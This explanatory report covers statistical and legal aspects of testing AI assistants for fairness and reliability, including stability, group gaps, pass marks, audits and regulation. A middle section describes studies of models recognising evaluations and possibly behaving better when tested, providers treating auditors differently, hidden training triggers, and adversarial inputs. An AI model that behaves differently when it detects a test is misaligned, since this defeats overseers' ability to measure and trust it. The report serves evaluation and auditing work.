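Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) argue in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* that removing content arbitrarily violates fair procedure even if it doesn't exclude anyone across many platforms. They compare a moderation model whose decisions depend on random choices during training to a judge who tosses a coin. They base their argument on international human rights law, which allows restrictions on speech only if they are necessary and provided for by law. The argument is strongest against governments, because these rules bind private companies only indirectly.

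Random refusals can also produce a gap between groups if one group is more likely to try again. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 30% of requests from each group at random, and 80% of the refused first-language customers ask once more, compared with 40% of the refused second-language customers. After the second attempt, 13% of first-language customers and 22% of second-language customers still have no refund, although the assistant treated both groups identically.

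### When one group gets less stable answers

Answers can be less stable for one group than another even when both groups have the same average error rate. Suppose the assistant succeeds 80% of the time for both first-language and second-language customers. For first-language customers, it grants the same 80% of complaints on every run. For second-language customers, it has an 80% chance of granting any complaint on each run. Two runs of the same complaint then disagree 32% of the time for second-language customers and never for first-language customers.

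There is little evidence on how often predictions are less consistent for one group than for another. Cooper and colleagues found that predictions were less consistent for men than for women in the Old Adult dataset, but saw almost no difference by race in COMPAS, and they report that such differences were rare overall. Gomez and colleagues found that about 30% of moderation decisions could change with the random seed used in training. The share was higher for posts that mentioned LGBTQ topics than for posts tagged as misogynistic or misandrist. The study grouped posts by what they were about rather than by who wrote them.

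Both studies compare separately trained models that predate current systems. Neither shows whether a deployed language model gives some people less stable answers when they send the same request twice. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured repeated runs for only one patient description, and Priest's main figures combine all 36 styles.

A tester can measure how stable the answers are for each group by sending every version of every complaint at least twice and comparing how often the repeats disagree. To tell a disagreement rate of 4% from one of 6%, they would need about 1,860 separate complaints per group, each sent twice. They should also report success rates, because a group with a lower success rate will often get less stable answers. If every complaint in a group has the same chance of success, repeats disagree 9.5% of the time at a 95% success rate and 25.5% at 85%.

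## What testing from outside can miss

All the measurements so far are reliable only if the assistant handles the tester's complaints as it handles real ones and the test includes the kinds of complaint on which the assistant fails. Otherwise, even a large and carefully analysed test can give the wrong answer.

### Tests that are simpler than real use

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real résumés under names that suggested different races and genders, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With a short prompt, the interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by at most about 2 percentage points on all four open-weight models. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers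 page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates.

Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) reacted in ways that would have been hard to predict:

| Prompt | Gap between Black and White candidates |
|---|---|
| Short prompt, yes-or-no answer | Close to zero |
| Meta's details added, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 points |
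| Meta's details added, reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| The same, with an instruction to accept only the top 10% | The gap returned |

The last row uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected nearly everyone. The gap was about as large after the researchers deleted the phrases in Meta's description that praise diversity, so those phrases don't seem to explain it.

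These models are from 2025 or earlier, and even the longer prompts lacked a detailed job description, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the gap is in real hiring. It is still good evidence that a gap that doesn't appear with a short prompt may appear with a longer one.

Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, show other ways a reasonable test can mislead. In one experiment, five small models summarised 250 invented résumés for a social work job, each under names typical of four ethnic groups. The researchers first graded the summaries with ROUGE, a common score based on how much of a reference summary's wording reappears. Every model scored almost equally well for all four groups, and Llama 2 7B scored highest overall. But when another language model acted as hiring manager using Llama's summaries, it selected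 white candidates for interview about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic ones, a difference of about a dozen candidates out of 250. With summaries from Gemma 2 2B, the largest gap was under 2 points.

To find the source, the researchers had Llama summarise résumés without names and added the names afterwards. The hiring model then showed much less bias, so the summaries had caused most of the gap. Differences in simple measures such as the summaries' length and tone would have been a warning sign. The hiring manager was simulated, so we can't infer much about real hiring from the size of the gap, but the lesson still applies to the grocer. If the assistant only drafts a summary for a human agent, the tester needs to measure what the agent decides.

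The paper's other three experiments changed the test conditions. In one, seven models each wrote 1,000 questions meant to provoke offensive remarks about women. Llama 3 8B did worst of four chatbots on all the questions combined, but best on those written by Mistral 7B. In another, Gemma 2 9B seemed less prone than Gemma 2 2B to toxic remarks about gay people when the provocation opened the conversation, but more prone when it followed a few exchanges about mathematics or health. The last experiment used an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3. Raising a setting that users can change made pictures of Latina women much more sexualised, while pictures of white, Asian and Black women hardly changed.

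The best protection is to test the finished product, with the company's own instructions in place, and to vary the same details that customers do. Suppose the grocer's tester can run 4,000 matched pairs and suspects that three details matter: a photo, an earlier message in the conversation, and a mention of past refunds. Including or omitting each one gives eight combinations, with 500 pairs each. If 5% of pairs have different outcomes, the 95% interval for the average gap is about plus or minus 0.7 points, the same as if all 4,000 pairs used one combination. The interval for each combination is about plus or minus 2 points, which is narrow enough to detect a gap like Mistral's.

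### When the model recognises a test

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better during the test. Needham and colleagues measured this ability in 2025 by giving nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asking whether each came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. This is the same kind of score used for the error detectors described earlier, where guessing scores 0.5.

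Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the company's older ones. All 12 models are older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so current models may do better.

The results depend heavily on which question the model is asked. When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 whether the motivation behind an exchange was a practical task or a measurement, it classified as tests at most 5% of transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, it classified more than 89% as tests. Both answers are defensible, because a benchmark can contain a realistic task. Li and colleagues therefore choose up to five of 20 questions separately for each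 model. Using the same questions for every model lowers a score by up to 0.08.

Recognition scores also depend on which real conversations a study uses, so they are hard to compare across studies. In a separate comparison of six models, all six judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use. Which model had written the replies explained 11% of the variation in these judgments.

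The rate at which a model identifies tests when asked is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what happens in an ordinary test, because the question itself suggests a test. Waiting for the model to mention a test can give too low a figure. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Anyone who counted only the unprompted mentions would have concluded that recognition was becoming rarer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six open-weight models, also found that what models represent internally about being tested differs from what they write.

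Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In one study that Donnelly and colleagues review, researchers altered models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken the sense of being tested. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. In another study they review, researchers inserted or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models, which had at most small effects on the models' answers. In the 2026 name audit described earlier, models usually called identical lists fairness tests, but they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby.

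A tester can at least calculate a worst-case failure rate for real use. Suppose 5% of test runs fail, and the model recognises 45.5% of the cases as tests and never fails on those. Its failure rate on the others is then 5% ÷ (1 − 0.455), or 9.2%, which could also be its rate in real use. The calculation assumes that the recognised cases are otherwise as hard as the rest. If the model recognises nearly every case, the calculated rate becomes too high to be useful.

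A model is less likely to recognise that it is being tested when the test uses real messages, with their typos and irrelevant details. OpenAI reports this benefit from replaying past conversations to forecast rare misbehaviour, according to AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026).

Testers who control the system prompt can also check directly whether telling a model that it is or isn't being tested changes its behavior. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it took a prompt for a test. On real chat messages from WildChat, the model added the sign 15% of the time. This rose to 62% when its instructions stated that it was under evaluation, and fell to 0.2% when they stated that it was not. Telling the model that it was "in deployment" lowered the rate only to 8%.

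A tester can run the same cases with a statement that this is not an evaluation, and again with a neutral sentence of the same length as a baseline. If the failure rate is clearly higher with the statement, the model's recognition that it is being tested is probably hiding failures. Similar rates are only weak evidence that it isn't, because an ordinary model may not believe the statement as readily as one trained for this experiment.

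### When the provider treats auditors differently

A provider that knows which requests come from an auditor could answer them more carefully than its customers'. The auditor's own results would not reveal this, so the auditor needs answers given to other people. For example, volunteers can send the same complaints from their own accounts at about the same time. If the assistant fails on 5% of the auditor's complaints and 8% of the volunteers', about 430 matched pairs may be enough to detect the difference, as in the earlier example with two groups of customers. Writing new cases for each audit and keeping them private until it ends also helps.

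In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) designed Auditopus, a system that lets many organisations pool their queries. Hospitals, employers and consumer groups may each hold too few realistic cases for an audit, and privacy law may prevent them from sharing those cases. In Auditopus, each participant sends its own cases to the AI system and shares only four numbers: how many cases it sent from each of two groups, and how many in each group got a positive decision. Adding up these counts gives the same gap in positive-decision rates between the groups that a single auditor holding all the cases would find.

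Adding the counts can give a very different result from averaging the participants' gaps. Suppose two consumer groups test the grocer's assistant, and the second receives much harder complaints:

| | First language, refused | Second language, refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer group 1 | 36 of 900 (4%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 1 point |
| Consumer group 2 | 20 of 100 (20%) | 189 of 900 (21%) | 1 point |
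| Counts added together | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) | 194 of 1,000 (19.4%) | 13.8 points |

If the pooled complaints match the grocer's real mix, 13.8 points is the correct overall gap. But most of that gap exists because second-language customers send more of the hard complaints, so the participants should also publish their separate gaps.

Pooling creates a new risk, because a participant working for the provider can invent its counts and nobody else can check them. Auditopus therefore collects the counts in rounds and compares each participant's new counts with its own earlier ones. Counts that differ from the expected values by *S* standard deviations get a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + *S*)². The weight falls to 1/4 when *S* is 1 and to 1/81 when *S* is 8, the maximum the system uses. Honest participants lose some weight through chance, but much less than those who keep changing their counts to cancel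 out everyone else's.

Biswas and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which guessed people's occupations from their biographies. The test had 20 honest participants and between 1 and 19 dishonest ones. An audit cleared the model if it estimated the gap at 5 points or less. No audit should have cleared the model in the cases below.

| True gap | Cleared with no defence | Using the median | Using a trimmed mean | Using Auditopus |
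|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 points | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 points | 97% | 46% | 71% | 0% |
| 6 points | 100% | 20% | 53% | 9% |

The median and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values, are standard protections against false reports. They work badly here because an honest participant with unusual cases also looks like an outlier.

Every audited model had a gap above the limit, so the experiment doesn't show how often Auditopus would flag a fair model as unfair. The dishonest participants also did not coordinate their reports. Most importantly, Biswas and colleagues assume that the provider cannot distinguish the pooled queries from ordinary traffic. This is more plausible when real cases come from many organisations, but the experiment tested only protection against dishonest participants, not against a provider that gives auditors different answers.

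### Hidden causes and untried inputs

A matched test can show that changing a name changed the decision, but not what happened inside the model. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't reliably show this either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

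The researchers learned more from the open-weight models because they could change the models' internal activity. They found the patterns that distinguished Black from White and male from female candidates, and held those patterns at a neutral midpoint. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting, even when the only hint of race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse. This is strong evidence that the models' internal representation of race contributed to the gaps. The method is also a possible remedy, though it reduced scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

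Testing on a random sample of complaints finds failures in proportion to how often customers trigger them, so it can miss a failure caused by a rare wording. But someone who wants a refund they aren't owed can keep trying different wordings to find one that works.

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box access largely because tests from outside can miss failures. Testers cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and their tests have missed hostile prompts and hidden triggers planted during training. A finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists, but ruling out all failures requires further assumptions. The earlier bounds for tests that found no failures depend on one such assumption, because they cover only inputs from the same source as the test cases.

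An auditor with access to the weights can search for failures more systematically. They can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to find inputs that make the model fail. These inputs can be strings of apparent nonsense that no human tester would think to try. The auditor can also train the model a little further to check whether it still has dangerous knowledge that it refuses to share.

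Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may adapt its answers to a user's politics. A black-box tester can only look for signs of this in sample answers. If an auditor with internal access found no trace of the user's politics in the model's activity, this would be stronger evidence that the model treats conservatives and liberals alike. Documents about the model's development can also help. If they show that the people who rated the training examples were unrepresentative, for instance, the auditor knows which biases to look for first. Casper and colleagues also warn that a weak audit can do harm by giving the public false confidence in a system.

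An outside tester can reduce the problem by getting hostile inputs from several people and several models, as Zollo and colleagues recommend. Inputs found with full access to an open-weight model are also worth including, because they sometimes work on closed models. Even with these steps, a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none.

### Why black-box tests are still needed

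Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks are competitive with white-box ones, particularly against language models, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. Methods that read a model's internal activity are also still unreliable. Donnelly and colleagues tried three kinds on their section-sign model to see whether they could predict when the sign would appear. The best version of each kind had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four test sets, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. On one set, none of these versions did clearly better than guessing. So internal access would not yet settle whether a model had recognised a test.

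Biswas and colleagues disregard everything a provider publishes about its system. They argue that the auditor cannot verify self-reported information, so only the system's answers can be trusted. This seems too strict, since a document can help an auditor decide what to test even if it proves nothing. But even an auditor who has the weights has to query the product to learn whether customers get the same model, with the same filters and instructions. This supports Cen and Alur's view of black-box access as a minimum. It is also compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since an auditor with white-box access can run every black-box test too.

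### Deeper access in 2026

Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the most advanced systems had been given only black-box access and some documentation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents independent assessment as a way to check safety claims and find blind spots.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 (METR, 2026). It could query the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safeguards, and read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about risks. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published report.

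METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses part of an Anthropic risk report and draws on non-public documents. METR saw five passages missing from the public version of the report and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark which conclusions depend on this non-public evidence.

Both companies later announced broader arrangements, Anthropic in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

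| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Control over publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic compares the METR staff to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

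Most journalists, researchers and customers have no such agreement. The evaluators inside these companies study the developer's models, not every product built on them. If the grocer's own instructions make its assistant refuse valid refunds, someone still has to send complaints to the assistant to find out.

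## Setting pass marks and reporting the result

The grocer's tester now has a failure rate and a group gap, each with a margin of error. To decide whether the grocer should use the assistant, someone also has to choose the highest failure rate and the largest gap that customers should have to accept.

### Choosing the limits

Statistics can't set these limits, but it helps to turn them into numbers of people. If second-language customers send 10,000 valid refund requests a year, a failure rate of 5% means 500 wrongful refusals. A gap of 3 percentage points means 300 refusals that would not have happened at the other group's failure rate. The grocer can also compare the assistant with its human staff. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends human baselines but warns that they must also be statistically sound, so a few remembered mistakes by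 staff are not enough.

A single limit for all failures is usually too crude. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), in which the group behind the agent reliability study described earlier responds to draft US testing guidance, cites aviation, where the required reliability depends on how bad the consequences of a failure would be. The grocer might tolerate partial refunds in 5% of cases, outright refusals in 1%, and charges to the customer's card in one case in 10,000. Showing that the last limit holds takes about 30,000 runs without such a charge, so it may be cheaper to block the assistant from charging cards.

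The limit also depends on whether a person checks the assistant's answers. The Princeton researchers note that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to help a person who checks its work, but not to act alone. Accepting 90% is reasonable only if the person actually checks.

### Comparing the limit with the bound

Suppose the grocer sets a limit of 5%. The tester draws 300 valid refund requests at random, sends each one once, and counts 12 failures. The observed failure rate is 4%, below the limit, but the 90% interval runs from 2.3% to 6.4%, so the true rate could easily be above 5%.

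The test shows that the assistant meets the limit only if the upper end of the interval is below 5%, and that it breaks the limit only if the lower end is above 5%. Under this rule, each claim has at most a 5% chance of being wrong when the true rate is exactly at the limit. With 12 failures, the data don't support either claim.

The verdict therefore depends on who has to prove their case:

| Failures in 300 requests | If the tester must prove harm | If the company must prove safety |
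|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | Pass | Pass |
| 9 to 21 | Pass | Fail |
| 22 or more | Fail | Fail |

The middle row covers a wide range because the test is small. With 300 requests, even an assistant with a true failure rate of 3% has only about a 45% chance of being shown to be safe. About 630 requests would raise that chance to 80%. A company that has to prove safety needs either a product with a failure rate well below the limit or a larger test.

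The same reasoning applies to gaps between groups. The police face-recognition data in the earlier equivalence test didn't show that the gap was under 5 points, but they don't show that it was over 5 points either.

### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur compare this choice to a legal presumption. An auditor can presume that a system complies and look for enough evidence to reject that, or presume that it doesn't and require enough evidence to clear it. The second presumption gives the company a reason to provide more data. Under the first, the company gains nothing by handing over data, because thin evidence leaves the presumption of compliance in place.

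This is a strong argument for putting the burden of proof on the company when it controls access to the system and wants permission to use it. The argument is weaker when an outsider makes a public accusation. A journalist who reports that the assistant discriminates should be able to show it, and the company's failure to prove otherwise is not enough. The same 12 failures can therefore be enough reason for the grocer to refuse to buy the assistant but not enough for the journalist to report that it discriminates.

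A tester can avoid some confusion by allowing for three results: the assistant meets the limit, the assistant exceeds it, or the test is inconclusive. The plan should state what happens after an inconclusive result. If the tester will run a second batch of cases, the limits for both stages have to be calculated together, because extending a test after a disappointing result makes it easier to pass.

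Having several limits affects the two burdens differently. Suppose an assistant must prove that it meets five limits. If it breaks one, it still has at most about a 5% chance of passing overall, because it must pass the test for that limit. But a good assistant is also more likely to fail. With a 90% chance of passing each test, it passes all five only 59% of the time if the tests are independent. If an accuser instead tests five limits and reports any that seem broken, a product exactly at all five limits has up to a 23% chance of being falsely accused at least once, so the accuser needs to correct for multiple comparisons.

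### The four-fifths rule

The best-known pass mark for group differences predates the AI systems it is now applied to. In 1978, four US federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover hiring tests and other ways of choosing workers. Under these guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. California's fair employment agency had used an 80% test earlier in the 1970s. The rule was a way to decide which employers to look at more closely. The ratio alone does not establish or rule out illegal discrimination.

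The four-fifths rule works badly with small samples because it doesn't account for chance. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists half of the applicants in each of two groups, and an auditor looks at 20 applicants from each. Although the true rates are equal, there is a 46% chance that the lower observed rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher one. In a large sample, the rule can be too lenient. If a tool shortlists 5,000 of 10,000 applicants in one group and 4,250 of 10,000 in another, the ratio is 0.85 and the tool passes, although chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 7.5 percentage points.

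High approval rates make the 0.8 threshold even more lenient. If the grocer's assistant grants 98% of valid requests from first-language customers, the ratio falls below 0.8 only when it grants fewer than 78.4% of those from second-language customers. At that point, it refuses valid requests from second-language customers almost eleven times as often.

The 1978 guidelines qualify the 0.8 threshold. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. For a refund assistant, a limit on the gap in wrongful refusals between groups is a better pass mark than the 0.8 threshold.

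### What the law requires

None of the main laws gives a tester a simple number that makes a system safe.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force, with enforcement since July 2023 | Yearly published impact ratios for some hiring tools |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | No required impact assessment |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay it | Tests against limits that the provider sets in advance |
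| Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act | In force, but federal agencies have pulled back | No duty to test, though a disparity can be evidence in court |

Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no pass mark for the ratios, so an employer can comply even if they are poor. The city's rules also refer to a "statistically significant" audit without saying what the auditor should presume. Cen and Alur point out that such a requirement can be impossible to meet. If the auditor presumes a tool is fair, and it is, collecting more data will not produce a statistically significant confirmation.

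Compliance appears to be low. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 of the required notices to applicants. The other employers may be exempt, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

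Colorado has moved away from compulsory testing. Its 2024 AI Act, which never took effect, would have made companies assess the impact of high-risk systems. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that removes the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). It also removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Companies must instead tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision, and explain the tool's role if the decision goes against them.

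The new law covers jobs, loans, housing, education, healthcare, insurance and essential public services, so most grocery refunds fall outside it. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay the law's start. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the start date as 1 January 2027. Enforcement may be light at first, because the state's attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that this promise doesn't bind the attorney general and asks for at least twelve months to comply.

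California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day and give some employers an indirect reason to test. Zweifel-Keegan explains that businesses must normally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to a human. A tool used only to assess whether applicants can do a job is exempt if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer who relies on the exemption would be wise to have evidence that the tool meets both conditions.

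The EU AI Act comes closest to the approach in this section. Its high-risk category includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Providers must test these systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand, and must examine their data for bias. Where appropriate, the instructions for use must also report performance for specific groups. Providers set the thresholds themselves, so they can still choose easy ones, but they can't do so after seeing the results. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing those for uses such as recruitment to as late as December 2027, and Goodwin reports the political agreement on a delay.

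In US federal law, the central question is disparate impact. Under Title VII, an applicant can challenge a hiring practice that disadvantages one group more than others, even if the employer did not intend it. The applicant first has to prove the disparity. The employer then has to prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicant can win by proving that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative. A black-box test can help with the first step and sometimes with the last.

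In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give lower priority to disparate-impact enforcement, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue. With less help from federal agencies, they are more likely to need evidence from outside testers.

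### Technical guidance

Voluntary guidance covers how to test in more detail than these laws do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a first draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. It still appears to be a draft, since the responsible NIST centre's announcements page showed no final version in early December 2026 and international guidance from July linked to the draft. NIST's separate report AI 800-3 covers the statistics. A newer draft, AI 200-2, sets out a four-stage method for organisations that build their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

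Princeton University researchers asked NIST to make reliability a separate goal in AI 800-2. The draft treats the number of runs per case mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want to make repeated runs a basic requirement, because you can't distinguish an agent like assistant A from one like assistant B from a single run. They also ask that reports include the variation between runs of each task, the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, and that they not present a single run as proof of reliable performance.

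Their comment also warns that faulty answer keys can distort reliability measures more than accuracy. An agent that solves a task, states high confidence and gets marked wrong looks overconfident. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, almost every agent's predictability score improved. They also argue for publishing transcripts. When they read full transcripts, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the accuracy scores didn't show. The researchers recommend their own framework, but the case for repeated runs doesn't depend on it.

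The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the international network's first best-practice document, published in July 2026. The document recommends running each case several times, calculating how many cases the test needs, and giving intervals around the results. Evaluators who adjust their prompts should do so on one set of cases and report results only from another. Otherwise, they will partly be measuring how well they tuned the prompts to those cases.

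The International Network's document does not cover agents, tests of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, the building of new tests, or the interpretation of results. The grocer's tester has to deal with all four. Much of the document's advice on running a test still applies, but the document provides no pass mark and no rule for deciding who has to prove what.

### What a report should state

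The main result should fit in a few sentences that include the limit. A report could say, "From 1 to 3 December 2026, the assistant wrongly refused 12 of 300 valid refund requests, drawn at random from October's complaints. This is 4%, with a 90% interval from 2.3% to 6.4%. The limit was 5%, so the test does not show whether the assistant meets it."

Anyone who wants to repeat the test exactly needs the test cases, but publishing them lets a developer train on them or correct only the answers to those cases. The tester can publish a sample and give the full set to an independent reviewer. The rest of the report can be public unless it contains personal data.

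| Topic | What to state |
|---|---|
| Decision | The definition of failure, the limits, who had to prove what, and when the tester fixed these |
| System | Product, version, route, region, settings and dates, and whether safeguards were on |
| Cases | Their source and number, how the tester chose them, and which ones the tester used to adjust prompts |
| Groups | How the tester assigned group labels, and the number of people as well as cases |
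| Runs | Runs per case, their order, and every exclusion with its reason, counted by group |
| Grader | The full rule or prompt, and its error rates for each group, with the number of human checks behind them |
| Results | Successes and total runs for every case, as well as the averages |
| Uncertainty | The interval, how the tester calculated it, and whether it covers only these cases or new ones too |
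| Stability | How often answers to the same text disagreed, for each group |
| Comparisons | Every comparison the tester planned or tried, any correction, and any change to the plan |
| Severity | The worst failures, with transcripts |
| Test recognition | Any remarks by the system about being tested |
| Records | The code version, and where reviewers can find the logs of the system and of any model grader |
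| Independence | Who paid, who provided access, and who could edit or delay the report |
| Scope | The products, languages and uses that the test did not cover |
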